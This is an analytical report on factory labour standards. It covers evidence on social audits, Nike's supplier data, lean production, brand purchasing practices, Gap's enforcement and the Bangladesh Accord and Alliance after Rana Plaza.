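Two months after the Karachi factory fire, a fire at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh killed more than 110 people. The audit there was too narrow in scope. The reporter Steven Greenhouse told Democracy Now! (2013) that a monitoring company that worked for Walmart had admitted it did not check whether factories had emergency exits or fire escapes. Auditors had also passed factories in the Rana Plaza building before it collapsed in 2013.

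### Evidence on better methods

Short and colleagues found that unannounced visits, the most obvious remedy, produced a gain small enough to be due to chance. Auditors who arrive unannounced can find a locked door, but surprise helps them less when managers keep false records all year or workers are always afraid to speak.

Interviewing workers away from the factory looks more promising. O'Rourke's evidence of abuse at Tae Kwang Vina and the Worker Rights Consortium's first findings at Hansae came from such interviews. But interviews cannot measure fumes, and workers who agree to talk may have more grievances than their colleagues. Off-site interviews are also slow and costly, which helps explain why only 10% of 250 large fashion brands in a 2020 survey reported using them.

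O'Rourke also recommended hotlines and prepaid letters, which would let workers report a violation when it happens instead of waiting for an auditor's visit. The evidence for these is indirect. Anner's study found that violations of union rights were far more prominent in complaints to the Fair Labor Association than in its audits. Hotlines also depend on workers trusting them and on someone having the power to act on the calls.

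Changing who pays the auditor has better statistical support. Short and colleagues cite research on other kinds of auditing, including a 2013 study by Esther Duflo and others, which also found that auditors were more lenient with clients who paid them. If the brand pays, the supplier loses its financial influence over the auditor, but Than T.'s shortened report was for a brand. An independent body could choose and pay the auditor, as the Fair Labor Association came to do, although companies still provide much of the association's income. Human Rights Watch also wants audits and corrective plans published so that workers and local unions can challenge false reports.

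Even when violations are detected, someone has to pay to remedy them. Transparentem, an investigative non-profit, found signs of forced labour at eight Malaysian clothing factories, where migrant workers were losing wages to recruitment fees. It contacted 46 brands that bought from the factories. Thirty-four agreed to work on remediation, and eight contributed money to repay the workers.

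## What Nike's own audit data showed

Nike measured its suppliers in two different ways in the early 2000s, so its data can be used to check whether better audit results mean better conditions. The company gave both sets of results to Richard Locke of MIT and his colleagues, who published their study as a working paper in 2006 and a journal article in 2007. In the article, they used data on Nike's 800-odd suppliers from 1998 to 2005 to examine whether years of inspections had improved the factories.

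### Two measures of the same suppliers

Nike launched its management audit in the summer of 2002, after scandals over the outside firms it had hired. Its own compliance specialists gave each factory advance notice and spent about 48 hours on the audit, spread over several days. They checked more than 80 items on hiring, treatment of workers, communication with managers and pay. Each item had a weight, and a factory that fully complied with Nike's code scored 100.

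The other measure, the compliance rating, was a letter from A to D. Nike's local compliance manager assigned it after considering the management audit, shorter safety inspections, any visit by the Fair Labor Association (FLA) and whatever Nike's staff had noticed at the factory. Nike's managers used the letters more than the scores when deciding where to place orders, because the letters were easier to understand.

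On their first management audit, 575 factories scored an average of 65, with individual scores from about 20 to 90. Average scores differed little by product (68 for shoes, 66 for clothing and 64 for equipment) but much more by location. The average was 77 in the Americas, 71 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 61 in a northern Asian group that included China and Vietnam, and 58 in a southern Asian group that included India and Indonesia. Locke and colleagues thought the overall average suggested that conditions were less terrible than one might fear. But a total score is hard to interpret, since a factory can make up for poor marks on working hours with good ones on hiring.

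Nike audited 117 factories twice, and their average score rose from 64 to 70. The average for factories having their first audit also rose, from 64 in 2002 to 67 in 2004.

Most factories' letter grades did not improve. For 763 factories with more than one rating, the researchers compared the first letter with the latest. The grade was the same at 323 factories (42%), lower at 275 (36%) and higher at 165 (22%). Ninety-four factories had dropped by two or three letters.

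### Why the scores and grades disagree

The two results cover different groups of factories, and Nike did not pick the 117 at random. It was more likely to return to "strategic partners" (suppliers it wanted to keep long term), to factories that made a large share of their goods for Nike, and to factories in countries with weak legal systems. Locke and colleagues argue that these biases roughly cancel out, because strategic partners tended to score well and the others badly. This helps explain why the 117 started at almost the same level as the rest, but it does not show that they would improve at the same rate. Strategic partners may have had more help from Nike and more reason to please it. A fair comparison would need the letter grades of the same 117 factories.

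Nike's compliance staff told the researchers that the company's standards had also become stricter. On a scale where A is 4 and D is 1, the average grade fell from 2.95 in 2002 to 2.55 in 2003. The fall came soon after Nike introduced its most rigorous inspection, the management audit, which counted towards the grade. Some factories may have dropped from B to C because Nike inspected them more closely, even if conditions had not changed. So the lower grades at 36% of factories do not prove that conditions got worse there. But stricter standards cannot explain why audit scores rose.

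Factories may have learned to pass the management audit, which would explain both results. The audit relied heavily on documents, and by the second visit a factory's managers knew what the auditors would ask for. Interviews with Nike's compliance staff suggested that suppliers were preparing their paperwork better and perhaps coaching workers, but that the local managers who assigned the letter grades were not fooled. If so, the grades are the better guide. But each grade depended partly on one person's opinion of the factory's management, and the people assigning grades may have used different standards.

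The data are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributed. But even with about 90 compliance staff and years of inspections, Nike could not show from its own records that most of its suppliers had improved. This finding is more convincing than it would be from a critic, because Nike collected the data itself and had good reason to want a better result.

### Which factories scored better

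In the working paper, Locke and colleagues also looked for features that high-scoring factories shared. In their main calculation, they used the first audits of 311 factories to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

The clearest pattern was that factories scored better in countries where people trust and obey the law more. The researchers measured this with an index from 0 to 100, and a factory in a country 50 points higher on the index scored about 9 points better on the audit. In research beyond Nike, Toffel, Short and Ouellet similarly found that factories complied better in countries that had made binding commitments to protect workers and had a free press and active NGOs. Codes therefore seem to work best where workers already have other protection, although brands often justify them as a substitute for weak governments.

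Factories that Nike's staff visited more often also scored higher, by about half a point per visit. The pattern remained when the researchers left out visits by compliance staff, so more inspections alone did not explain it. During fieldwork, the researchers learned that many of the other visitors were production and quality specialists helping suppliers reorganise their work. A factory that plans its work better needs less overtime and can afford to pay more. Its managers also have a reason to treat workers well, since workers they have trained could leave for a competitor.

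A factory that worked only for Nike scored about 9 points lower than one that did almost no work for it. This doesn't fit well with the theory that codes work through a brand's bargaining power, since Nike should have the most power over factories that depend on it. Locke and colleagues suggest that several brands together may put more pressure on a factory than one can.

None of these patterns proves causation. Nike's production staff may have spent their time at factories that already had capable managers. Countries with reliable courts tend to be richer, and their workers may have better alternatives to a bad job. Some results were also fragile. Strategic partners scored almost 4 points higher in the main calculation, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for region. The measured features explained only 22% of the differences between factories, or 37% with region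 included.

### Testing lean manufacturing

To learn whether better production methods improve working conditions, researchers have to follow the same factories before and after their methods change. Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke could do this in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2015) because Nike introduced a new production system to its clothing suppliers gradually.

In a traditional clothing factory, each worker sews one seam over and over, and bundles of unfinished clothes pile up between work stations. A garment that needs a few minutes of labour can take several days to make. Lean manufacturing, which Nike adapted from Toyota, removes most of these piles. Workers sew, iron and pack on a single line, check their own work and signal problems. Suppliers paid for managers to attend eight weeks of training at a centre in Sri Lanka, which did not cover labour standards. Nike's staff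 later visited the factories to certify the new lines.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at factories that adopted lean production with the change at factories that did not. This removes the influence of lasting differences between factories, such as location, and of events that affect all of them. Their data on labour standards covered 300 factories in 11 countries from 2009 to 2013, and 64 of those factories adopted lean production. By then Nike gave separate grades from A to D for labour and for health, safety and the environment. A factory got a C in labour for at least one serious violation, such as an isolated failure to pay the minimum wage, and a D for critical violations, such as giving auditors false information or using forced labour.

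Adopting lean production reduced a factory's chance of getting a C or D for labour by 15 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 points. At factories without lean lines, about 41% of labour grades were that low. The grades depended mostly on whether factories paid wages accurately, provided legal benefits and respected limits on hours, so conditions probably improved in these areas. The researchers found no significant effect on health and safety. They suggest this is because managers improve pay and hours to keep the workers they have trained, whereas a new fire exit costs money and does less to stop people leaving.

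The safety result also shows that simple comparisons can mislead. In the 2014 financial year, lean factories had safety grades almost half a letter higher than other factories. Lean production did not cause most of that gap, since the lean factories' grades had improved only slightly more than the others'. The earlier findings on visits and the rule of law came from simple comparisons like this one.

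Nike invited larger, long-standing suppliers to adopt lean production, and all of them accepted, so the lean factories were not a random sample. If their grades had already been rising faster, that trend could have been mistaken for an effect of lean production. The researchers found no significant difference in the two years before adoption, and the gains grew steadily afterwards, which supports their explanation that lean production raised the grades. But when they allowed for separate trends in each country, the estimated gain in labour grades fell from 0.29 of a letter to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The result was more robust in a second version of the test, which used the share of a factory's lines that were lean.

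The results also varied by country. Labour grades rose by more than half a letter in India, Malaysia and Thailand, although only three Indian factories had adopted the system. In China, which had nearly half the factories in the study, the researchers found no improvement. Chinese suppliers had often converted fewer of their lines. Workers there also had little independent representation, so managers may have changed the factory layout without giving workers more say.

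All of these grades came from audits. A factory that learns to track its production closely may also keep better pay records, which could raise its grade even if its workers are paid no more. Even so, this is stronger evidence than exists for most of Nike's other efforts, and it concerns a programme meant to make factories more efficient.

### Whether other brands did better

Locke went on to study other companies' suppliers, including those of the electronics firm Hewlett-Packard. Distelhorst and colleagues summarise his 2013 book as finding, much like the original Nike study, that conditions had improved at some factories but had stagnated or got worse at many others. Their own data suggest that factories change slowly. When Nike audited a clothing supplier's labour standards twice in a row, it gave the same grade 73% of the time. Many of those factories were complying both times, but others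 kept failing.

Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour scholar at Cornell University, has assembled evidence from many more brands, including records from a global auditing company. In one study he and his colleagues examined the Chinese suppliers of a clothing company and a home products retailer. According to Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, a summary of that study for managers, suppliers with higher audit scores had no fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay and social security, and neither did suppliers that had worked for the brand longer or sold it more of their output. A rising score like that of Nike's 117 factories may therefore not mean fewer violations either.

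Kuruvilla also tried to measure how often audits are wrong. According to a review of his book published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, more than half of the audits in his data were unreliable in some countries. Unreliable audits make it hard to tell whether conditions are improving or worsening. If auditors become better at spotting false records, a factory's results may get worse while its treatment of workers stays the same.

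One exception, in Kuruvilla's book, is a home products retailer whose suppliers made "remarkable progress in compliance over a short time frame", according to the abstract on ScienceGate. Another is a clothing and equipment retailer studied by Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019), which persuaded factories to improve and dropped those with poor records, although it did not reward better compliance with larger orders. Both cases show that a brand can get results from its suppliers, but the usual result in this research is slow or uneven change, and the second retailer already had a strong reputation for addressing labour conditions.

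### Nike's figures since 2020

Nike no longer reports the old letter grades. It now publishes the share of facilities that meet its "foundational" standards for labour, health, safety and the environment, and aimed to reach 100% in its 2025 financial year. The figures below come from Nike's sustainability data for the 2024 financial year, which ended in May 2024. That year, the company extended the measure to more of its material suppliers, its distribution centres and its own plants that make air cushioning for shoes.

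| Financial year | All facilities | Facilities in the original group | Facilities added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94% | 94% | Not included |
| 2022 | 60% | 77% | 12% |
| 2023 | 70% | 85% | 31% |
| 2024 | 87% | 93% | 68% |

The figures in the first column fell sharply after 2020 and then largely recovered. Much of the drop came from adding facilities that Nike had not measured before, as a company taking the problem seriously would want to do. But the figure for the original group also fell by 17 percentage points, which the wider scope cannot explain. By 2024 it was roughly back where it had started. The facilities added later improved a great deal, at least according to the audit data.

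The standard is also fairly low. In 2024, 536 of Nike's 623 rated facilities held a bronze rating, which means "baseline compliance" with the code. Another 13 had silver, and none had earned gold in any of the five years. The remaining 74 had serious or critical problems.

Nike now does very little of the inspecting itself. Of the 1,569 audits it counted in 2024, its own staff carried out 20 and the FLA three. More than half were environmental assessments, and most of the others came from a shared industry programme. Nike also had PwC check some of the report's figures, but those named concern energy, emissions and water.

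At factories that make finished goods, only 1.4% of the violations in these audits concerned freedom of association, and 0.4% concerned harassment and abuse. Auditors rarely detect either, so these percentages are a poor measure of how common the problems are.

### What reporters found about pay

Nike also says that factory workers earn an average of 1.9 times their local minimum wage before overtime. In April 2025 ProPublica, an American news organisation, compared this claim with a payroll list for 3,720 employees of Y&W Garment, a Cambodian factory that had made clothes for Nike. Only 41 of them, about 1%, earned that much, even with bonuses and incentives. Phan Oem, who had packed clothes for 12 years, still earned the minimum wage of $204 a month, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. She reported working up to 76 hours a week. During the lean study,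 Nike's grading rules counted it as a serious violation if more than a tenth of employees worked over 60 hours a week.

Wages at one factory cannot disprove Nike's average of 1.9. But that average excludes more than a third of the 1.1 million people who make Nike's products, because the company has concentrated on collecting wage data from its biggest suppliers. Nike has not said which of its 37 producing countries the figure covers. If smaller factories pay less, the true average is lower.

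Indonesia is a more important test, because Nike has bought shoes there for decades. *Nike claims of factory workers earning nearly double minimum wage 'not true'* (Kish, 2026) reported that workers there disputed the claim too. Reporters interviewed roughly 100 workers in three regions, who said they earned the minimum wage or slightly more. The workers were not a random sample, but their accounts were consistent. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Nike replied that its figure was a global average and that pay naturally varied. Publishing an average for each country would show how much pay varies between them.

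A Nike official also told the reporters that the company cares more about whether workers earn a living wage and, if not, whether their employers are trying to pay one. But Nike's choice of factories makes a living wage harder to reach. In a separate analysis, ProPublica and The Oregonian/OregonLive found that over the past decade, jobs at Nike's suppliers had grown dramatically in parts of Indonesia where the minimum wage is below one leading estimate of a living wage, and had shrunk overall where it met that estimate. One of the growing regions is Central Java, where wages are far lower than in Jakarta but food and housing are not much cheaper.

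## How brands' buying undercuts their own codes

Many brands, including Nike, buy in ways that work against their own labour standards. The compliance department tells a factory to shorten hours and pay people properly, while the buying department asks the same factory for a lower price, an earlier delivery or a late change to an order. The ways a brand sets these terms are called its purchasing practices.

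In their study of lean production, Distelhorst and colleagues mention compliance managers who complain that purchasing staff do not take them seriously. Some brands have publicly admitted that poor forecasting, last-minute changes and too many styles contribute to the violations their inspectors find.

Suppliers describe the same conflict. In a 2016 ILO survey of 1,454 suppliers in 87 countries, 93% had customers who expected them to follow a code of conduct (Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro, *Purchasing practices and working conditions in global supply chains*). About half of these suppliers got no help in meeting it, and only 9% got financial help. Price mattered about twice as much as working conditions in deciding who won an order.

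### From the order to the violation

Low prices affect wages most directly. In the ILO survey, 39% of all suppliers and 52% of those in textiles and clothing had accepted orders in the past year that did not cover their costs, mostly to secure future orders. Nearly a third of suppliers said that such prices could leave them struggling to pay wages or overtime. A manager who cannot legally cut pay can demand more work for the same money, for example by raising a sewing target from 80 to 90 operations an hour. If a brand pays late, the next month's wages may be late too, because the factory has already bought the fabric and paid its workers by the time it ships the clothes.

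A short lead time (the time from order to shipment) leads to overtime. A factory cannot hire and train new workers for a three-week rush, so it keeps its existing workers late and may threaten those who want to go home. In the survey, 59% of suppliers said short lead times caused extra overtime, and 41% blamed inaccurate technical specifications.

*Squeezing workers’ rights in global supply chains* (Anner, 2019) describes how uncertain orders often lead to hidden subcontracting. Factory owners who cannot predict next month's orders hire only enough people for a quiet month. When several orders arrive at once, they accept them all, because refusing one may mean losing the customer. If even a 70-hour week is not enough to finish the orders, the factory sends some of the work to another workshop, usually a smaller and more dangerous one, which the brand may not have approved. Uncertain orders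 also encourage owners to rent cheap, unsafe buildings, because they must pay rent even in quiet months.

The same pressures make managers more hostile to unions, because a union may win higher wages that the brand's price does not cover, or call a strike that delays a shipment. Anner's *Predatory Purchasing Practices in Global Supply Chains and the Employment Relations Squeeze* found that suppliers in India under pressure in 2017 and 2018 also used short contracts to avoid paying benefits, and that some supervisors abused workers verbally or physically to speed them up.

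Much of this evidence comes from suppliers, who have an obvious reason to blame their customers. Fewer than 4% of those the ILO contacted replied, and they may have been unusually dissatisfied. The ILO also compared suppliers, allowing for size, industry and the country's level of development. Where buyers imposed prices below cost, hourly wages were 11% lower. Where fewer than half of orders came with enough time, people worked nearly 3% longer, or about 70 hours a year. These are correlations, and a badly managed factory may both pay less and attract worse customers. The effect on hours is also fairly small, so purchasing practices probably explain only part of the excessive overtime that auditors find.

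### The supplier's calculation

Pressure from a buyer changes what suppliers gain by breaking the rules, though they can still choose to comply. In 1979 the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Robert Smith modelled how an employer decides whether to obey a minimum wage law. Harrison and Scorse (2004) set out this model in *Moving Up or Moving Out?* and note that firms facing an anti-sweatshop campaign have a similar choice.

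Let S be the money a factory saves by breaking a rule, p the probability of detection, and F the penalty. If nobody detects the violation, the factory keeps S. If somebody does, the factory loses the saving by paying what it owes, and it also incurs F. The expected gain is therefore (1 − p)S − pF. A supplier that cares only about profit will comply only if pF exceeds (1 − p)S.

Suppose a factory can save $20,000 a year by underpaying overtime, and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, losing the saving, and paying a penalty. The expected saving is 0.9 × $20,000, or $18,000. The expected penalty is a tenth of the full penalty, so the full penalty has to be more than $180,000, nine times the saving, before it is more profitable to pay overtime properly.

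A brand's main penalty is to stop ordering, because it cannot fine a supplier as a government can. Suppose this factory sells the brand $2 million of clothes a year, which cost $1.8 million to make if it follows the rules. Losing the brand's orders for a year would cost it $200,000 in profit, just enough to make it comply. Small changes in the brand's behaviour can make it stop complying.

| Invented case | Penalty needed | Profit at risk | Supplier's choice |
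|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Over $180,000 | $200,000 | Comply |
| Brand cuts its price by 5% | Over $180,000 | $100,000 | Violate |
| Even chance that the brand will leave anyway | Over $180,000 | $100,000 | Violate |
| Rush orders raise the saving to $30,000 | Over $270,000 | $200,000 | Violate |

The price cut halves the value of keeping the customer. It doesn't change how much the factory gains by underpaying overtime, because the factory loses the same $100,000 whether or not it cheats. A supplier also has less reason to protect an unreliable buyer's business, which may disappear anyway. If the price falls so far that an honest factory loses money on every order, the threat to stop ordering does little to deter cheating.

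When auditors rarely detect a type of violation, even a generous buyer may be unable to threaten a penalty large enough to deter it. If the chance of detection is one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $1.98 million, almost the full value of the brand's yearly orders. This is another reason to expect codes to do less for union rights, where violations are hard to detect, than for fire extinguishers, which auditors can easily check.

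Real managers do not know p. Some obey the law because they think they should, and others want to comply but cannot organise the work well enough. Still, the model shows why a brand that pays for more inspections while cutting the prices it pays suppliers may get no better compliance.

### Prices, deadlines and cancellations

The best-known evidence on how much pressure brands put on suppliers comes from Bangladesh, the largest clothing exporter after China. Anner surveyed 223 suppliers there in 2016 and 2017. The average price they received for a garment had fallen from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016, before adjusting for inflation. Average lead times had fallen from 93 days to 86, and buyers were taking about 20% longer to pay after shipment. Four in five suppliers said buyers sometimes or often changed an order's specifications after production had started.

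Suppliers' costs rose during the same years. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, Bangladesh's government raised the monthly minimum wage from $39 to $68, and new safety programmes required expensive repairs. Yet 87% of suppliers said their buyers had not raised prices after the wage increase. Some of the others told Anner that the price increase had lasted only one production cycle. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that suppliers' profit margins fell by 13.3% between 2011 and 2016, to an average of 7.69%.

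Measuring from 2011 probably exaggerates the squeeze. Cotton prices had more than doubled in the year to February 2011, so some of the later fall in garment prices may reflect cheaper cotton. Anner's stronger evidence is from trade data for 2015 to 2017, when the price of cotton rose 22% while American importers paid over 10% less for Bangladeshi cotton trousers. Exchange rates explain very little of that. Anner also reports that real wages fell by 6.47% after the 2013 increase, but this is the fall in the minimum wage's dollar value, which is a poor measure of what workers could buy in Dhaka.

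In spring 2020, as the pandemic closed shops, many brands cancelled or postponed orders, including some for clothes that factories had already sewn. At the average margin Anner found, a supplier that gets nothing for a finished order needs the profit from about 12 others of the same size to cover the loss. Under pressure from campaigners, some brands later agreed to pay in full. Vaughan-Whitehead (2021), in *Decent work from a Global Supply Chains’ perspective*, describes the pandemic as confirming and worsening existing problems. The cancellations gave suppliers reason to doubt that good behaviour would protect their future business, as with the unreliable buyer above.

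### Whether compliance brings more orders

Distelhorst and Locke found in *Does Compliance Pay?* that factories that spent money on better conditions gained business, which suggests that brands don't care only about price. They used records from a sourcing agent, a company that finds factories for retailers, covering more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries from 2009 to 2012. The agent audited the factories and showed the results to its customers.

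In 2012, factories that passed received 64% more in orders than those that failed, but they were also larger and delivered on time more often. The researchers therefore followed each factory over time and found that when one moved from failing to passing, its yearly orders rose by about 4% (plausible range 1% to 7%). The effect was clear only in clothing, the industry campaigners had targeted most, which suggests that campaigns had some influence on buyers.

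Whether 4% is enough depends on whether it comes from higher prices or larger orders, which the data do not separate. In the hypothetical case above, selling 4% more clothes at the old price would bring in $80,000 of sales but only $8,000 of profit, less than the $20,000 the factory can save by cheating. A 4% higher price for the same clothes would bring in $80,000 of profit. But buyers reward a passed audit, so a factory that hides its violations gets the same reward. The reward therefore works mainly by giving the factory more to lose if it is caught. At the end of the study, 79% of factories were still failing.

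This result is consistent with Anner's, because buyers can give more orders to factories that pass their audits while paying all of them less per garment.

Not all brands reward compliance. In *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) examined every order that Active, their name for a North American sportswear and equipment company, placed from January 2012 to June 2015. A factory whose violations rose from below the typical number to above it received about $243,000 more in orders the next season, though the plausible range is $21,000 to $465,000. Lower prices or faster delivery did not explain this. Some other tests found no such increase, but none found that Active rewarded improvement.

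For example, in October 2014 auditors discovered that one of Active's suppliers had falsified its records of working hours. Active's compliance staff met with the factory's managers and worked with them on corrections. Meanwhile, Active's buyers ordered $2.3 million of goods from the factory over the next three months, about as much as in the same season a year earlier. By the following summer the factory had corrected all but one of its violations. Active then stopped buying from it because of poor quality and late deliveries.

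Of the 13 factories that Active dropped, ten came from the half with more violations. But the company valued stable relationships and found it hard to move orders around, so it had few rewards or penalties to use between warning a factory and dropping it. Campaigners often ask brands for long-term relationships with factories, and Active's experience suggests that these can also make it harder to use orders as a reward.

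### Gap's threat to stop buying

In mid-2016, Gap's buying managers began warning suppliers that failed its audits that they could lose orders if they did not improve, which allowed researchers to test the effect of the threat. Before then, a supplier that failed got a plan for correcting its violations and extra help from the compliance staff, but it rarely lost business. After the change, failing suppliers still got help, and Gap usually gave them at least one more chance.

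Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, used data from more than 1,000 factories between 2010 and 2019 to compare factories that barely failed an audit with those that barely passed. Factories just below and just above the pass mark are probably similar, so a difference between them at the next audit is likely to be an effect of the failing grade.

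Before the change, failing an audit had almost no effect on a factory's next score. Afterwards, failing made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. This fits the supplier's calculation, because Gap had raised F by making the loss of orders a realistic prospect.

The result applies to factories near the pass mark, and much worse ones may have seen no hope of passing. The researchers also measured success by another audit, which a factory can pass by hiding its violations better. They found similar results in independent audits by Better Work, a joint programme of the ILO and World Bank, so Gap's inspectors had probably not just become more lenient.

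*Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (2025), the published version of the study, adds that the threat worked best on suppliers that had many competitors and on those that had worked with Gap for a long time. Both groups probably had more to lose. Competition among suppliers therefore seems to help a brand enforce its code, but it also lets the brand push prices down. The study does not show whether Gap paid its suppliers enough to cover the improvements it demanded.

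### What brands could change

Linking orders to compliance has the best evidence behind it. The Fair Labor Association already asks its members to show that their orders correlate with suppliers' labour results. The Gap study suggests that this can work if the buying managers deliver the message themselves. But if a brand withdraws its orders, workers can lose their jobs and the brand loses its influence over the factory, so the threat of withdrawal is most useful if the brand rarely has to carry it out.

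The threat also does nothing about the price brands pay. One proposed remedy is to ring-fence labour costs, with the brand and the supplier working out how many minutes of labour a garment needs and what those minutes should cost, then excluding that sum from price negotiations. In the mid-twentieth century, American garment unions won similar agreements that made clothing companies pay their contractors a fair price and take direct responsibility for some labour costs. The universities' stalled Designated Suppliers Program would also have tied prices to wages.

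The cost of paying living wages is modest for a brand but large for a supplier. Distelhorst and Locke cite a Fair Wear estimate that living wages in China and Vietnam would add between 2% and 12% to the price importers pay for a garment. A supplier with a margin of 7.69% could not absorb the upper end of that range. Even if the brand ring-fences this money for wages, the factory may keep it, so someone still has to check the payroll. The brand may also recover its costs by pushing down the rest of the price.

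Many brands prefer voluntary commitments to buy responsibly. Human Rights Watch's *Paying for a Bus Ticket and Expecting to Fly* draws on interviews with suppliers, auditors and hundreds of workers. The organisation wants brands to monitor and correct their own buying as well as their suppliers' conduct. One way is to ask suppliers. Better Buying, a programme run by the industry group Cascale, collects suppliers' anonymous ratings of buyers, so they can criticise a customer without risking its orders.

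Better Buying's recent results are mixed. The 2025 index covered the year to April 2025, when new American tariffs were beginning to disrupt trade. *Better Buying's Latest Report* (Wright, 2025) describes uneven progress and reports that suppliers in North America were struggling to get paid for their orders. *Repeat Subscribers Outperform Benchmarks as Better Buying Releases First Report under Cascale* (texfash) adds that some buyers refused to accept audits that suppliers had already completed. A shorter survey in October and November 2025 gathered 974 ratings from 51 countries and regions, and Cascale announced the results under a more positive headline, *Responsible Purchasing Practices Improving in Consumer Goods Supply Chains* (2026).

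Companies that subscribed to the index more than once scored better than the benchmark. They may have learned from the ratings, or companies that already treated their suppliers well may be more willing to keep paying for criticism. Subscribers also choose to take part, so their scores are weak evidence about the worst buyers.

A supplier usually cannot enforce such a commitment, and may lose the customer if it complains openly. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* points out that no alternative to company-run enforcement, including binding agreements with brands, has spread far. The largest attempt so far is the Bangladesh Accord, which made brands share responsibility for the cost of safe buildings.

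## The binding Bangladesh Accord and the company-run Alliance

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building on the outskirts of Dhaka, Bangladesh's capital. A municipal engineer judged it unsafe, and the shops and bank on the lower floors closed. Managers at the building's five clothing factories told workers to come in the next morning or lose their jobs. The building collapsed on 24 April, killing more than 1,100 people. Kabeer, Haq and Sulaiman (2019), in *Multi–stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza*, link the managers' threat to overdue orders from foreign buyers.

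Auditors had visited two of the factories shortly before the building collapsed, but social audits at the time generally ignored building structure. The workers had no strong union to back them if they refused to go in. The government rarely enforced its building code, and about a tenth of members of parliament had a direct business interest in the clothing industry.

The Worker Rights Consortium, the Clean Clothes Campaign and Bangladeshi unions had already drafted an agreement in 2012 under which brands would pay for safer factories. It needed four companies to take effect, but only the American firm PVH and the German retailer Tchibo signed. After Rana Plaza, the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI pressed brands to accept a version of it, which became the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in May 2013.

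Several large American retailers refused to sign the Accord. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, the economist Laura Boudreau attributes this to the unions' role and to a clause that exposed brands to binding arbitration. In July, Gap, Walmart and others launched their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

### The two agreements compared

Both programmes were due to last five years and promised inspections, repairs and training. They differed mainly in what brands owed and to whom. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) describes most of these differences.

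| Term | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, from 20 countries | 29, nearly all North American |
| Unions | Signatories, with as many steering committee seats as the brands | No board seats, only an advisory committee |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration, enforceable in the brand's home courts | No binding arbitration |
| Minimum commitment | Five years | Two years |
| Orders | Maintain volumes from Bangladesh for two years | No commitment |
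| Repair costs | Brands must agree terms that make repairs affordable | No matching duty |
| Factories that fail to make repairs | All members stop buying | All members stop buying |
| Inspection reports | Public | Public, though not at first |
| Complaints | The Accord investigates and decides | Anonymous helpline |
| Refusing unsafe work | Protected if the worker believes the building is unsafe | Protected only in "imminent and serious danger" to life |

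The Alliance also called itself legally binding, but this applied only to its members' fees. If a brand did nothing about a dangerous supplier, no union or worker could take the brand to arbitration. Under the Accord, the unions were parties to the contract and could enforce it. The Alliance's founding document describes the group's primary purpose as furthering its members' "common business interests" by making factories safer.

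The Accord and the Alliance also had different rules on retaliation. A factory that punished workers for raising safety concerns became ineligible to supply any Accord brand. The Alliance had no rule against such punishment for its first nine months, and then let each brand decide whether to keep buying from a factory that retaliated.

Neither programme gave every group involved a say in how it was run. The Accord's steering committee had three seats for brands, three for unions and none for factory owners, and the ILO chaired it. The Alliance gave a board seat to the president of the Bangladeshi garment manufacturers' association, who resigned in July 2015 over disagreements with the Alliance.

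Companies in both programmes jointly banned unsafe factories, which was the biggest change from ordinary codes of conduct. A factory can often survive losing one customer, especially one that pays badly, but it is much harder to survive losing the Alliance's 29 companies or the Accord's 200 at once.

### Inspections, repairs and exclusions

By the end of its first term in May 2018, the Accord had inspected more than 2,000 factories and found over 150,000 hazards, according to Ahlquist and Mosley's *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives* (2021). Factories had corrected nearly 90% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. The Accord's inspectors returned every three or four months, far more often than the Fair Labor Association's.

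The Alliance carried out more than 900 inspections. When it closed in December 2018, it reported that 428 factories had completed every material item in their repair plans. Boudreau puts the Alliance's supplier base at 600 to 700 factories.

Repairs were slow under both programmes. About four years after the collapse, only a quarter of the Alliance suppliers that Boudreau studied in 2017 had finished at least 90% of the required work. The unfinished repairs were often the expensive ones.

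The first inspections identified some factories that might be an immediate threat to life. The Accord referred 34 of these to a government review panel and the Alliance referred 26. As a result, 16 Accord factories and eight Alliance factories closed, including four that belonged to both groups.

By September 2016 the Accord had also cut off 41 factories for failing to make progress, and the Alliance had suspended 97. The Alliance's total eventually reached 179, though it covered far fewer factories than the Accord, so on this measure the voluntary programme was stricter. Brands could evidently punish their suppliers without a contract with unions. The contract mattered more for enforcing the brands' own obligations, which no outsider could do under the Alliance.

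Identical repair rates would not show whether one design worked better than the other, because about half of the Alliance's factories also supplied Accord brands. The same repair, such as a new fire door, could count as a success for both programmes. The programmes had agreed on common standards for structural, fire and electrical safety, and they accepted each other's inspections of shared factories.

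The Accord and the Alliance also influenced each other. Donaghey and Reinecke argue that the Alliance had to match parts of the Accord to look credible. It set up its labour committee under this pressure, and the committee then asked for the rule against retaliation. If Donaghey and Reinecke are right, some of the Alliance's results are due to the Accord, and a company-run programme with no rival might have done less. The Accord also had reason to show that its inspections were at least as rigorous as the Alliance's.

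By late 2016, when Donaghey and Reinecke wrote, no other major accident had occurred in a Bangladeshi garment factory. This is their best indication that the programmes worked, though three years is a short time to judge the risk of rare disasters. Still, inspectors had found serious hazards in almost every factory, and correcting them very probably saved lives.

### Lost wages and complaints

When an unsafe factory closed, the Alliance got money to workers faster than the Accord did. It paid them two months' wages from its own fund, often within days, and expected the employer to pay two more. It is unclear how often employers did.

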